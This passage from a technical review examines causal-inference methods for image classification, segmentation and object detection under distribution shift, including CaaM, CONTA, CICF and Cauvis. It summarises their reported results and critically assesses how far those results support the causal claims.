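Suppose the images are divided into a sky split and a ground split, and half the images in each show birds. In the sky split, 90% of the birds have spread wings, compared with 10% in the ground split. In both splits, 5% of the other animals have a similar outline. An animal with this outline is a bird with probability 0.95 in the sky split and 0.67 in the ground split. A method such as IRM penalizes the network for relying on a feature whose predictive value changes this much, even though wings are a good reason to call an animal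 a bird.

Wang and colleagues also derive the problem formally. Let b be the background and m a useful part such as wings. They trace the error to a formula that contains P(m | X, b) in place of P(m | X). That change does no harm by itself, because summing over m gives back the ordinary back-door formula. The error arises when the split records wings as well as background. The adjustment then weights each combination by its overall frequency:

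$$\sum_{b,m}P(Y\mid X,b,m)\,P(b,m)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\sum_{b,m}P(Y\mid X,b,m)\,P(m\mid X)\,P(b)$$

The first sum weights wings by how often they appear in the collection, while the second weights them by what the image shows. The warning about over-adjustment is therefore sound, but the published derivation does not prove it.

### How CaaM chooses its own splits

CaaM does not need context labels. It alternates between training the network on the current splits and looking for new ones. The training step minimizes three losses together:

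$$\min\ \mathrm{XE}(f,\,c+s)+\mathrm{IL}(g,\,c,\,\mathcal{T})+\mathrm{XE}(h,\,s)$$

XE is the ordinary classification loss, IL is an invariance loss, 𝒯 is the current set of splits, and f, g and h are simple classifiers.

- The first loss trains c and s to predict the label jointly, so that together they keep all the predictive features, including context.
- The invariance loss uses a separate classifier on c for each split and penalizes differences between the classifiers' weights. At test time, CaaM uses their average.
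- The third loss trains a classifier to predict the label from s alone.

The second step keeps the network fixed and reassigns images to splits, usually four, to maximize the invariance loss on s. Suppose s encodes grass. The loss is high if one split contains mostly cows on grass and another mostly other animals on grass, because grass then predicts "cow" in the first split but not in the second. The next round of training penalizes c for any information about grass it still contains. Wang and colleagues repeated the two steps 5 to 20 times, starting from an ordinary trained network that they assumed had already learned to rely on context.

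They argue that each step improves the other until the splits are ideal. This assumes that causal features predict the label equally well in every possible split, so the algorithm cannot exploit them by reassigning images. That is doubtful when the algorithm can sort images freely, because it could put birds with spread wings in one split and birds with folded wings in another, which would bring back over-adjustment. A later section discusses whether any method can identify context from the data alone.

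### CaaM's results

The NICO experiment used ten kinds of animals. For each one, the training set covered seven contexts and included all the images from the most common context but only 2% of those from the rarest. Three more contexts appeared only in the test set.

The table compares CaaM with several other methods. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. ReBias trains features to be statistically independent of those from a second network that responds only to small patches. CaaM takes its invariance loss from Unshuffle, an earlier method. "Given splits" come from human context labels on NICO and from clusters of images with similar textures in the ImageNet experiments.

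| Method (with ResNet18) | NICO test (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 42.61 | 33.67 |
| Ordinary attention (CBAM) | 42.46 | 34.31 |
| Mixup | 41.46 | 37.71 |
| ReBias | 45.23 | 34.26 |
| IRM, given splits | 41.46 | 33.52 |
| Unshuffle, given splits | 43.00 | 34.41 |
| CaaM, given splits | 45.77 | 35.60 |
| CaaM, its own splits | 46.62 | 38.55 |

CaaM was the most accurate method on both tests. IRM, even with human-labeled splits, did worse than the plain network. ReBias came within 1.4 points of CaaM on NICO, and Mixup within 0.9 points on ImageNet-A, but neither did well on both. With T2T-ViT7, a small vision transformer, CaaM improved accuracy by less, from 35.62% to 37.61% on NICO and from 31.28% to 32.38% on ImageNet-A. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. A later section covers tests of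 CaaM by other researchers.

On NICO, the gain depended heavily on which images went into which split. When Wang and colleagues assigned images to splits at random in each round, accuracy was 43.38%, less than one point above the plain network. Resetting the network's weights in each round gave 44.46%, which suggests that what the network learns from earlier splits also helps. Human-labeled splits accounted for 3.2 of the 4.0 points gained on NICO, so the search for better splits added less than a point. The search added about three points on ImageNet-A, where the given splits were only texture clusters.

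The number of splits made little difference within a moderate range. Accuracy was 44.92% with two given splits, 45.77% with four and 45.74% with eight. But when every context had its own split, the accuracy of the intervention methods fell sharply. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a violation of positivity. The small number of training images in the rarest contexts could be another reason.

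They also measured how much of the most strongly attended area fell inside the box around the object, using images from nine broad ImageNet classes. This share rose from 69.73% with ordinary attention to 78.37% with CaaM in the convolutional network, and from 55.36% to 58.83% in the transformer. The convolutional network's gain is much larger than the one or two points that Yue and colleagues found for few-shot learning, and it supports the claim that CaaM moves attention toward the object. However, better attention does not guarantee better predictions, since Unshuffle raised the share to 73.61% but had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-A as ordinary attention. CaaM's attention also remained inaccurate for some images with several objects, such as two bears, or horses with people.

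If CaaM reduces reliance on context, it should help most where the context is unusual. Compared with ordinary attention, it improved accuracy by 13.37% on rare contexts and 9.64% on frequent ones. These must be relative gains, since overall accuracy rose by only about four points. Accuracy rose in both groups, whereas the subtraction method for rare classes raised it for one group and lowered it for the other. CaaM adds almost no parameters, but a version with two modules needs about 23% more computation per image than CBAM, and training takes several rounds.

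### Front-door attention

CaaM still needs splits to stand in for contexts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks*, avoid this by basing attention on front-door adjustment. They treat the features that attention selects as the intermediate variable M. In their account, an ordinary attention model estimates only

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_m P(m\mid X)\,P(Y\mid m)$$

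whereas the front-door formula replaces P(Y | m) with an average over other inputs x′. Their example is a captioning system trained on many pictures of men with snowboards. It may learn to write "man" when it detects a snowboard, without using the region that shows the person. If training combined the person with objects from other pictures, such as a bike or a mirror, the system would have to infer the word from the person.

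Their module has two parts. In-sample attention is ordinary attention over the current image or sentence. Cross-sample attention compares the input with a dictionary of 500 vectors, which start out as the centers of clusters of features from the whole training set. The network then combines the two results:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))\approx\mathrm{softmax}\bigl[g(\hat m,\hat x)\bigr],\quad \hat m=\sum_m P(m\mid h(X))\,m,\quad \hat x=\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid f(X))\,x'$$

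Here h and f are networks that turn the input into queries. The approximation is the same NWGM that Visual Commonsense R-CNN uses, and it has the same weakness when predictions vary a lot. As in that network, the attention weights depend on the current input, whereas the formula uses the overall frequency P(x′).

Adding the module to a captioning transformer raised its caption score from 128.5 to 131.7. The share of captions naming an absent object fell from 12.1% to 9.7%, and the accuracy of gendered words rose from 82% to 92%. Accuracy on questions about images rose from 69.82% to 71.27%, with a larger gain on counting questions, from 50.70% to 53.45%. The module also raised the accuracy of LXMERT, a larger pre-trained model, from 72.18% to 73.04%.

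The improvement on gendered words is the best sign that the module weakens a spurious correlation, but Yang and colleagues did not test the module on a data set built to have different correlations from the training data. The dictionary's contents explain only part of the gain in captioning. A dictionary with random starting values raised the score to 129.8, and one with 100 entries instead of 500 reached 131.1. *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) later used the same two kinds of attention in one module for answering questions about videos.

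### Approximating the front-door average with gradients

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*, apply front-door adjustment to image classification without a dictionary or an attention module. Their method, CICF, divides the network into an early part h and a later part f, and uses the output of h as the intermediate variable. The formula then requires a prediction that combines the features h(x) with every other training image x′. Li and colleagues argue that simply appending the features of x′ would not work, because the network could learn to ignore them. They represent the influence of x′ by the change it would make to the weights θ of f in one training step:

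$$P(Y\mid h(x),x')=f_{\theta-\alpha g_{x'}}\bigl(h(x)\bigr)$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss on x′, and α is the size of the step. Computing a separate prediction for every x′ would be too slow. To a first approximation, however, the average of these predictions equals a single prediction after one step along the average gradient ḡ. CICF estimates ḡ from 256 images, drawn from clusters within each class so that they represent the whole training set. It takes a trial step along ḡ and then trains the original weights to lower the loss after that step:

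$$\min_\theta\ \sum_x \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_{\theta-\alpha\bar g}(h(x)),\,y\bigr)$$

MAML, a popular method for training networks to adapt quickly to new tasks, also optimizes the loss after a trial step. Li and colleagues suggest that MAML works because it learns causal features too.

They tested CICF on four groups of data sets, training on three sets in a group and testing on the fourth. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Digits-DG has four collections of digits, Office-Home has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, and VLCS has four collections of photographs. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six runs. Automatic augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images.

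| Training | PACS | Digits-DG | Office-Home | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5 | 73.7 | 64.2 | 72.8 |
| ERM with CICF | 81.9 | 76.5 | 64.7 | 73.7 |
| ERM with automatic augmentation | 82.1 | 79.7 | 65.6 | 73.0 |
| ERM with both | 85.3 | 81.7 | 66.2 | 74.7 |

CICF improved the average in every case, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. The largest improvement was on sketches, where CICF raised accuracy with augmentation from 76.5% to 83.2%. Li and colleagues do not report how much the six runs varied. This omission matters most for the small gains on Office-Home. Augmentation alone did better than CICF alone on three of the four groups, but the two worked well together.

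These are real tests under distribution shift, but they give little support to the causal explanation. The formula needs P(Y | h(x), x′), which combines the features of one image, h(x), with a different image, x′. That combination essentially never occurs, so the data cannot supply this probability, and the trial step is an assumption about what it would be. Li and colleagues argue that their method satisfies positivity because an image always occurs with its own features, but the formula also needs those features to occur with other images.

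A simpler explanation comes from expanding the loss for small steps, where gₓ is the gradient on image x:

$$\mathcal{L}_x(\theta-\alpha\bar g)\approx\mathcal{L}_x(\theta)-\alpha\,g_x^{\top}\bar g$$

The last term favors weights for which a step that helps the average image also helps image x. This probably encourages features shared by photographs, cartoons and paintings, which could improve accuracy on sketches whether or not the procedure removes a confounder.

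### Sorting visual patterns into causes and confounders

Wu, Meng and colleagues try to identify confounders explicitly in *Explicit Modeling of Causal Factors and Confounders for Image Classification* (AAAI 2026). They are interested in complex scenes such as photographs of Chinese food, where an ingredient common to several dishes may confuse a classifier more than the background does.

A pre-trained detector cuts informative patches out of every training image, and a clustering algorithm groups similar patches. The method then calculates each cluster's purity, the share of its patches that come from its most common class. Clusters with purity above a threshold count as causal factors for that class, and the rest count as confounders. One branch of the network uses attention over the causal clusters as a form of front-door adjustment. The other branch estimates a confounder feature from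 the confounder clusters in the image and subtracts it from the features of the whole image.

On VireoFood-172, a collection of 110,241 photographs of 172 dishes, a standard vision transformer reached 88.51% accuracy and the full model 92.45%. Adding the patch features without either causal branch gave 90.45%, about half of the improvement. The attention branch raised this to 91.23%, and the subtraction branch to 91.46%. The earlier module for video questions scored 89.23%. These are averages of three runs, without a measure of spread. The experiments did not include a shifted test set, so they do not show whether the model relies less on spurious correlations.

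Purity is only a correlation between a pattern and a label. If grass appears behind cows and no other class in the training set, patches of grass will form a pure cluster, and the method will treat grass as a cause of "cow". The method can also overlook a real cause. Tofu is essential to both mapo tofu and braised tofu, but patches of it may fall into a mixed cluster. Wu and colleagues describe an error of this kind, in which the model gave too little weight to the tofu and too much to the sauce. Their method may be good at finding features that distinguish similar classes in the training set, but those features can still be spurious.

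### Recent modules tested under shift

In *Bridge*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested front-door adjustment in object detectors trained under one set of conditions and then evaluated on new cameras, weather or artistic styles. In their example, a detector trained on about 3,000 street scenes mistakes a bicycle near a pedestrian for a rider. They added a block to a frozen pre-trained network. The block reweights the network's features and projects them onto a small number of learned directions. Their detectors beat the best earlier method on all five benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.8 points of mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy.

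The gains under shift are encouraging, but the block does not compute the front-door average. That average runs over the whole training set and should be the same for every test image. Bridge estimates it from the test image's own features, so the block works more like a learned filter that removes minor variation. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) similarly keeps only the strongest components of an attention matrix, and describes this as back-door adjustment. Both methods could remove weak, noisy patterns, but a spurious correlation can be strong. If almost every bicycle in the training set appears with a rider, the filter may keep that combination as one of the main patterns.

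Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, provide clearer evidence that attention can separate an object from its context. Many convolutional networks average each feature over all positions in the image before the last layer, so a feature that responds to the object in one place and to the background in another becomes a single number that mixes the two. Their method, DAR, trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes its features, and replaces the average with attention. It then trains the attention module and the last layer on a small, balanced data set in which context does not predict the label.

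Chew and Wang tested the separation on images that join a photograph of an object to a handwritten digit. The photograph determines the label, but the digit is correlated with the label in the training data. They replaced one half of an image at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. In the ordinary network, the photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total effect. Retraining only the last layer on the balanced data raised this to 81.6%, and DAR raised it to 95.2%. The photograph's share was 95.6% in a network trained without the spurious correlation, so DAR removed nearly all of the digit's excess influence.

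DAR also had higher accuracy than last-layer retraining on minority groups in six benchmarks, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. Minority groups are the combinations of class and context in which the usual correlation does not hold. The table shows three of the benchmarks, with means and standard deviations over three runs. SpuCo-Animals has four animal classes with misleading backgrounds, and UrbanCars has more than one misleading cue in each image.

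| Benchmark | ERM (%) | Last layer retrained (%) | DAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.4 ± 0.7 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 74.6 ± 0.7 |
| SpuCo-Animals | 39.8 ± 1.7 | 63.2 ± 1.0 | 67.1 ± 1.7 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 ± 1.0 | 87.1 ± 0.5 | 89.7 ± 1.0 |

Most of the improvement over ERM came from retraining on balanced data, which does not require attention. On Waterbirds, a method that uses context labels to reduce the error of the worst group did better than DAR, at 76.7%. But attention added a benefit that extra trainable parameters could not, since on SpuCo-Animals, retraining the last convolutional layer as well as the classifier involved more parameters than DAR and helped less.

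DAR learns what to treat as context from the balanced data set, whereas CaaM must infer it. When Chew and Wang trained the same attention module to predict the digit instead of the object, the photograph's share of the effect dropped to 6.1%. The module can therefore extract either half equally well, depending on its training labels. DAR also needs the object and the context to occupy at least partly different positions. On colored digits, where the misleading color covers the same pixels as the digit's shape, DAR did about as well as retraining only the last layer.

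## How the methods are applied to segmentation and detection

A classifier labels what is in an image. A detector also draws a box around each object, and a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. In these two tasks, context can cause errors in an object's predicted extent even when its label is correct. If most photographs of horses include a rider, a network may recognize the horse but include the rider's legs as part of it.

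Researchers usually score a predicted mask by intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Suppose a horse covers 1,000 pixels, and the predicted mask contains all of them plus 500 pixels of rider. The score is 1,000/1,500, or 0.67. The average over all classes is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). A rider's leg is never part of a horse, so relying on context lowers this score even when the test images resemble the training images. Causal methods could therefore improve masks on such images, but that would not show that the network works well on unfamiliar ones.

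### Learning masks from image labels

The problem is worst when nobody has outlined the objects in the training images. Outlining everything in a 500-by-500-pixel photograph takes about an hour and a half, while listing the classes in it takes a few seconds. Weakly supervised segmentation trains a model to predict masks using only such lists as labels. *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a form of back-door adjustment for this task, called Context Adjustment (CONTA).

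The standard procedure starts with an ordinary classifier. For each class i, it computes a class activation map, which shows how strongly each position in the image supports that class:

$$M_i=\sum_k W_{i,k}\,X_k$$

Here Xₖ is the k-th feature map and W holds the classifier's weights. Positions with high values become seeds, which a further step expands into pseudo-masks. An ordinary segmentation network then trains on the pseudo-masks as if people had drawn them. If the classifier used the rider as evidence for "horse", the horse's mask includes the rider.

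Zhang and colleagues attribute three kinds of error in segmentation masks to context. Masks can blur the boundary between objects that often appear together, such as a horse and its rider. They can include part of the background, such as a patch of floor labeled as sofa. They can also omit part of the object. Car windows, for example, reflect their surroundings and look different in every picture, so the classifier relies on the wheels and the mask leaves out the windows.

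In their causal graph, the context C influences the image X, and both influence M, a description of the layout of that particular image. M in turn affects the labels Y. The adjustment is

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_c P\bigl(Y\mid X,\,M=f(X,c)\bigr)\,P(c)$$

CONTA represents the possible contexts by the average mask of each class. This is circular at first, because masks are what the procedure is supposed to produce. CONTA gets around that by repeating four steps:

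1. Train the classifier on the images and their labels, together with a context map M for each image. The map is empty the first time.
2. Compute the class activation maps and expand them into pseudo-masks.
3. Train a segmentation network on the pseudo-masks, and use it to predict a mask for every training image.
4. Average the predicted masks within each class, build a new context map for each image from these averages, and return to step 1.

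The new context map is a weighted sum of the average masks cᵢ:

$$M_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,c_i\,P(c_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_1X_m)^{\top}(W_2c_i)}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

X_m is the mask predicted for the image, n is the number of classes, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and every P(cᵢ) equals 1/n. CONTA attaches this map to the features in the last block of the classifier, and the NWGM approximation again reduces the sum over contexts to a single pass. As in Visual Commonsense R-CNN, the weights αᵢ depend on the image. A later section discusses the objection to this dependence.

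An average mask also captures little of the context. It shows where objects of a class tend to be and how much of the image they fill, but not the color of the floor or the texture of the grass. Zhang and colleagues themselves name the approximation of the confounder as CONTA's main limitation.

CONTA was tested on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. The table gives the mIoU in percent when CONTA builds on SEAM, an earlier method for weakly supervised segmentation. The scores for activation maps and pseudo-masks come from the training images, and those for the final segmentation come from the validation images.

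| Version | Activation maps | Pseudo-masks | Final segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM alone | 55.1 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| CONTA, round 1 | 55.6 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| CONTA, round 2 | 55.9 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| CONTA, round 3 | 56.2 | 65.4 | 66.1 |
| CONTA, round 4 | 56.1 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Plain segmentation mask instead of M | 55.0 | 62.7 | 64.0 |

CONTA feeds the output of a segmentation network back into the classifier, so its gain might come from the feedback alone. In the last row, the classifier received the image's own predicted mask instead of the context map, and the final score fell slightly below SEAM's. The class averages therefore contribute to the gain. They might do so by indicating the usual shape and position of objects, which would tidy up ragged masks whether or not it removed a confounder. Comparing the context map with a fixed average mask for each labeled class would help to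 separate these explanations.

CONTA also improved three other methods on PASCAL VOC, by 1.4 to 2.5 points. On MS-COCO, which has more classes and more crowded scenes, the gains were smaller, at 0.8 to 1.3 points. The gains were consistent but closed little of the gap to full supervision. The same segmentation network reached 80.8% when trained on hand-drawn masks.

The number of rounds also affects the scores. Zhang and colleagues describe the loop as an expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard way of estimating hidden variables, and conclude that it is guaranteed to converge. But the scores peaked in the third round and then fell. The researchers chose three rounds after seeing these results, which may slightly inflate the validation score. On the separate test set, CONTA scored 66.7% and SEAM 65.7%.

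None of these experiments tests CONTA under a distribution shift. The training, validation and test images come from the same collections, presumably with about the same share of horses under riders. CONTA draws somewhat better masks under these familiar conditions, but the results don't show how it would segment horses in a collection where riders are rare.

### Finding a box from image labels

Weakly supervised localization also learns from image labels, but it only has to place a box around the main object. *Knowledge-guided Causal Intervention for Weakly-supervised Object Localization* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) adapts CONTA's causal graph to this task. In its example, the box around a fish tends to be too large because the network treats the surrounding water as part of the fish. The method adds a "causal context pool" to a single network instead of alternating between two.

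The pool Q contains one map per class. Whenever the network assigns an image to class π, it adds the activation map for that class to the pool and uses the result to strengthen the image's features X:

$$Q_\pi\leftarrow \mathrm{BN}\bigl(Q_\pi+\lambda\,\mathrm{BN}(M_\pi)\bigr),\qquad X^{e}=X+X\odot \mathrm{Conv}(Q_\pi)$$

BN is batch normalization, which rescales the values; λ sets how fast the pool changes; and Conv is a small convolution. A second classifier, which shares its weights with the first, then makes the prediction from the strengthened features Xᵉ.

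The adjustment that Shao and colleagues derive averages over the contexts of all classes with equal weights, but the network uses only the map of the class it has just predicted. In effect, the pool strengthens features in the places where the network usually finds that class. This could preserve the original error, because if the activation maps for fish include water, the map in the pool will include water as well.

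The experiments can separate the pool's effect from that of the rest of the method. The table shows the share of photographs in the 200-species bird dataset CUB-200-2011 for which both the predicted species and the predicted box were correct.

| Backbone | Baseline (%) | With context pool (%) | With pool and expert networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 65.6 | 66.6 | 73.0 |
| InceptionV3 | 71.4 | 73.9 | 76.3 |
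| ResNet-50 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 81.6 |

The pool added 0.5 to 2.5 points. With VGG16 and ResNet-50, most of the improvement came from two "expert" networks, one for classification and one for localization, which the final network learns to imitate. With VGG16, the localization expert alone raised the score from 66.6% to 71.8%.

That expert arguably comes closer to an intervention than the pool does. It cuts the image along the predicted outline and classifies the object and the background separately. It is trained to give the correct class a high score on the object and a low score on the background, so the loss goes up if the network still scores the water alone highly as "fish". Shao and colleagues present this step as a way of balancing classification against localization, and use causal terms only for the pool.

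On ImageNet, the full method gained 1.3 to 2.8 points over the baseline, compared with 3.0 to 7.4 on the bird photographs. Shao and colleagues expected a smaller gain because ImageNet's backgrounds are more varied, so context and class are less closely associated. The results fit their explanation, although the full method also includes the experts. As with CONTA, the test images come from the same collections as the training images.

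### Hiding the source of an image from the detector

Detection research offers better tests of distribution shift. Researchers often train a detector on street scenes in clear weather and test it at night, in rain or in fog. They measure its performance by mean average precision, given here in percent.

Spurious correlations can hurt detectors. In an experiment on trucks and buses, *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* raised the share of white trucks in the training data from 75% to 90%. Truck accuracy rose by 4.2% on test images with the same bias but fell by 21% on unbiased ones.

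Adversarial training is one way to remove such cues. A domain classifier learns to predict which data set, or domain, an image came from using a detector's features, while the detector learns features that make this prediction impossible. If the detector succeeds, its features should no longer carry information about cues such as fog.

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-view Adversarial Discriminator*, found that adversarial training against a domain classifier leaves some domain information in the features. They trained a network this way until the classifier stopped improving, froze the features, and retrained the classifier with an extra block of layers. Its error began to fall again, so the features still contained domain information that the original classifier had not detected.

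Their detector therefore faces several domain classifiers at once. Each has its own encoder eᵢ, which transforms the features s before a classifier hᵢ sees them:

$$\max_{F}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \min_{h_i,\,e_i}\ \mathrm{err}\bigl(h_i(e_i(s))\bigr)$$

The classifiers minimize their errors, while the feature extractor F maximizes them. An additional loss pushes the encodings apart so that the classifiers don't all pick up the same cue. Xu and colleagues used three such "views" at two levels, the whole image and individual objects.

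The method also alters the training images. It splits each image into spatial frequencies and randomly rescales the lowest and highest ones, on the assumption that these carry most of the domain-specific information. The printed formula appears to rescale the middle frequencies instead, but this may be a notation error.

The table shows results for detectors trained only on Cityscapes, a collection of daytime street scenes. BDD100K is a separate collection of driving scenes. FSDR, the strongest non-causal method in the table, also randomizes frequencies.

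| Training | Synthetic fog | Synthetic rain | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2 | 36.3 | 24.0 |
| FSDR | 31.0 | 42.8 | 26.2 |
| Altered frequencies only | 34.1 | 37.9 | 25.4 |
| Altered frequencies, one domain classifier | 37.5 | 39.1 | 26.1 |
| Full method | 38.6 | 42.3 | 28.0 |

The full method clearly beat FSDR in fog and beat it by 1.8 points on BDD100K, but did slightly worse than it in rain. In fog, altering the frequencies produced 6.9 of the 11.4 points gained over ordinary training. Using multiple views added 1.1 to 3.2 points over a single domain classifier. There was no separate test at night.

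The method combines augmentation with adversarial training. It doesn't list contexts or average over them, so it is neither a back-door nor a front-door adjustment. The fog and rain tests are also a weak measure of whether a detector relies on co-occurring objects. Both sets add computer-generated weather to Cityscapes photographs without changing the arrangement of streets, cars and cyclists, so a detector that recognizes bicycles by their riders could still do well on them.

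Adversarial training can only remove differences between domains that have labels. If one label covers an entire data set, the domain classifier may detect that one collection has snowy roads and another dry ones, but training doesn't push it to detect that most cars within a collection are white. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) therefore groups the image features into clusters with K-means and treats each cluster as a separate domain. During training, it matches new clusters to stored ones to keep the labels consistent.

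A comparison of three detectors isolates the effect of splitting. All three were trained on foggy Cityscapes and BDD100K and tested on the clear Cityscapes images. Ordinary training scored 37.2. Adversarial training scored lower with one label per data set, at 35.6, but higher with clusters, at 42.3. When BDD100K was the test set instead, the scores were much closer, at 24.8, 25.1 and 26.4 respectively.

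The method also uses ordinary adversarial augmentation, adding small perturbations to the images that are computed to push the classification toward a randomly chosen class. The paper justifies this by comparing the perturbations to non-causal factors, on the grounds that neither has a causal link to the class and people barely notice either. The comparison is loose, because a snowy road or a white car is easy to see. With clear Cityscapes and BDD100K images for training and foggy ones for testing, the perturbations accounted for 4.3 of the 7.6 points that the method gained over ERM. The method scored 39.1, compared with 38.6 for DivAlign, the best competitor, which combines augmentation with an alignment loss. Adding the same perturbations to DivAlign raised its score to 39.2.

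The paper also reports that classifiers trained on eight contexts per animal in NICO and tested on two unfamiliar ones gained 1.2 to 2.1 points from the perturbations. This experiment did not involve the clusters, but in a separate check on NICO's car photographs, most clusters consisted largely of cars in a single context, such as on a road or with people.

That is encouraging, but K-means does not use causal information. A cluster could just as well correspond to a type of vehicle, and in that case, making features indistinguishable across clusters would remove information the detector needs. The detection loss discourages this, as it does in CaaM, which has the same risk when it sorts images into splits.

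### Keeping attention stable when the image changes

*Unbiased Faster R-CNN for Single-source Domain Generalized Object Detection* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The method alters each training image and requires the detector to respond in the same way to the original and altered versions. It does not use a domain classifier.

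The method makes two altered versions of each image. For the first, it randomly rescales the frequencies of the whole image, much as Xu and colleagues do. For the second, it cuts out each object with a pre-trained segmentation model, then alters each object and the background separately by blurring, recoloring, partly erasing or graying them. The training image is a random blend of the two versions.

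Three losses then compare the original with the altered image:

- An attention loss compares binary maps of the regions that the network responds to most. It is small when the two maps overlap. The detector also multiplies its features by the attention map before it proposes regions.
- A prediction loss asks for similar class probabilities for the same regions in both images.
- A prototype loss pulls the average features of a class in the two versions together, and pushes the averages of different classes apart.

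Liu and colleagues trained the detector on 19,395 clear-day images. This table shows how the parts contributed on new clear-day images and in two conditions not seen in training.

| Training | Clear day | Clear night | Daytime fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Faster R-CNN | 56.2 | 35.8 | 33.5 |
| With altered images | 60.4 | 38.6 | 36.1 |
| With altered images and attention loss | 59.5 | 39.7 | 38.1 |
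| With altered images and all three losses | 58.6 | 40.8 | 39.6 |

The altered images improved the score in every condition, most of all on clear days. The losses lowered it by 1.8 points on clear days but raised it by 2.2 points at night and 3.5 in fog, as expected if they made the detector give up cues that work only in the training conditions. This result is among the better evidence that a method in this group reduces spurious correlations, although the altered images alone supplied more than half of the gain at night.

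The paper writes the predictions for altered images with the do-operator. Altering an image does intervene on its colors, sharpness and frequencies, but the method does not average over a confounder. It also leaves every object in place, so cyclists still appear on bicycles and cars on the road. The attention loss only requires the attention maps for the two versions of an image to match, so a detector that attended to the road in both would satisfy it.

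The uneven results across classes are consistent with this limitation. At night, average precision rose from 49.8 to 66.1 for cars and from 36.3 to 49.1 for people, but fell from 29.2 to 26.4 for riders and from 17.5 to 14.7 for motorcycles. Riders and motorcycles usually appear together, and nothing in the training separates them.

### Prompts for a frozen network

*Causal Visual Prompts*, whose method is called Cauvis, changes the images only through standard augmentation. It freezes the weights of DINOv2, a large vision transformer pre-trained without labels, and adds visual prompts in every layer. The prompts are about 100 learned vectors that interact with the image features through attention. A two-branch adapter then processes the result. One branch is a small network meant to extract causal features. The other transforms the features into frequencies and keeps the high ones, on the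 theory that outlines are more stable across weather conditions than color and brightness.

The next table compares the methods in the four unseen conditions. CLIP-Gap guides augmentation with a model trained on images and text, G-NAS searches automatically for a suitable network architecture, and PDDOC uses prompts to focus on objects. None of the three relies on a causal adjustment.

| Method | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Daytime fog |
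|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 35.8 | 28.0 | 14.2 | 33.5 |
| CLIP-Gap | 36.9 | 32.3 | 18.7 | 38.5 |
| G-NAS | 45.0 | 35.1 | 17.4 | 36.4 |
| PDDOC | 38.5 | 33.7 | 19.1 | 39.0 |
| Unbiased Faster R-CNN | 40.8 | 33.2 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN with frozen DINOv2 | 55.4 | 59.0 | 43.4 | 50.6 |
| The same with Cauvis | 58.3 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 52.3 |
| Cauvis with a newer detector | 61.2 | 64.6 | 47.6 | 56.5 |

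Liu and colleagues' detector, Unbiased Faster R-CNN, scored 0.5 to 3.9 points higher than CLIP-Gap in all four conditions. Its results against two other methods from 2024, G-NAS and PDDOC, were mixed. G-NAS scored 4.2 points higher at night and 1.9 points higher in rain at dusk, while Unbiased Faster R-CNN led PDDOC by only 0.1 points in rain at night and 0.6 in fog.

Replacing the backbone had a far larger effect than any of these methods. With a frozen DINOv2 backbone and no causal component, Faster R-CNN scored 17 to 31 points higher than the ordinary version. DINOv2 therefore accounts for most of the margins, up to 31.4 points, that the Cauvis paper reports over earlier work. With the same detector and backbone, Cauvis added 0.7 to 2.9 points in the unseen conditions, where the causal account predicts an improvement, and lost 0.4 points on clear days. The gains are modest.

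Other prompt methods do almost as well as Cauvis. On the same backbone with the newer detector, Cauvis averaged 60.7 over the five conditions, including clear days, while SPT, which is not presented as causal, averaged 59.7. In rain at night, a method called EVP scored 48.4 and Cauvis scored 47.6. The paper also reports two different averages for the frozen backbone without prompts, 54.3 in one experiment and 57.5 in another, a difference about three times as large as Cauvis's lead over SPT.

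A test on Cityscapes images with artificial damage, such as noise, blur and snow, gives less support to the claim of robustness. Cauvis averaged 35.6 on the damaged images, compared with 29.3 for the same detector with a frozen DINOv2, but it also scored higher on undamaged images, at 54.6 compared with 44.0. Both detectors kept about two thirds of their normal score on damaged images, so Cauvis was more accurate overall but did not lose a smaller share of its score.

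Of the detectors in this section, only Cauvis claims to perform back-door adjustment. The argument starts by splitting the attention matrix into components of different strength, with singular values σᵢ and directions uᵢ. It then sets the average over confounders equal to the k strongest components:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P(z)}[f(X,z)]=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i$$

The paper presents this as an ideal that training approaches, and it holds only if the strongest components are the causal features. A strong spurious pattern, such as the white paint on the trucks, could be among the strongest components, as with Bridge. The singular values also vary from image to image, as CONTA's weights do.

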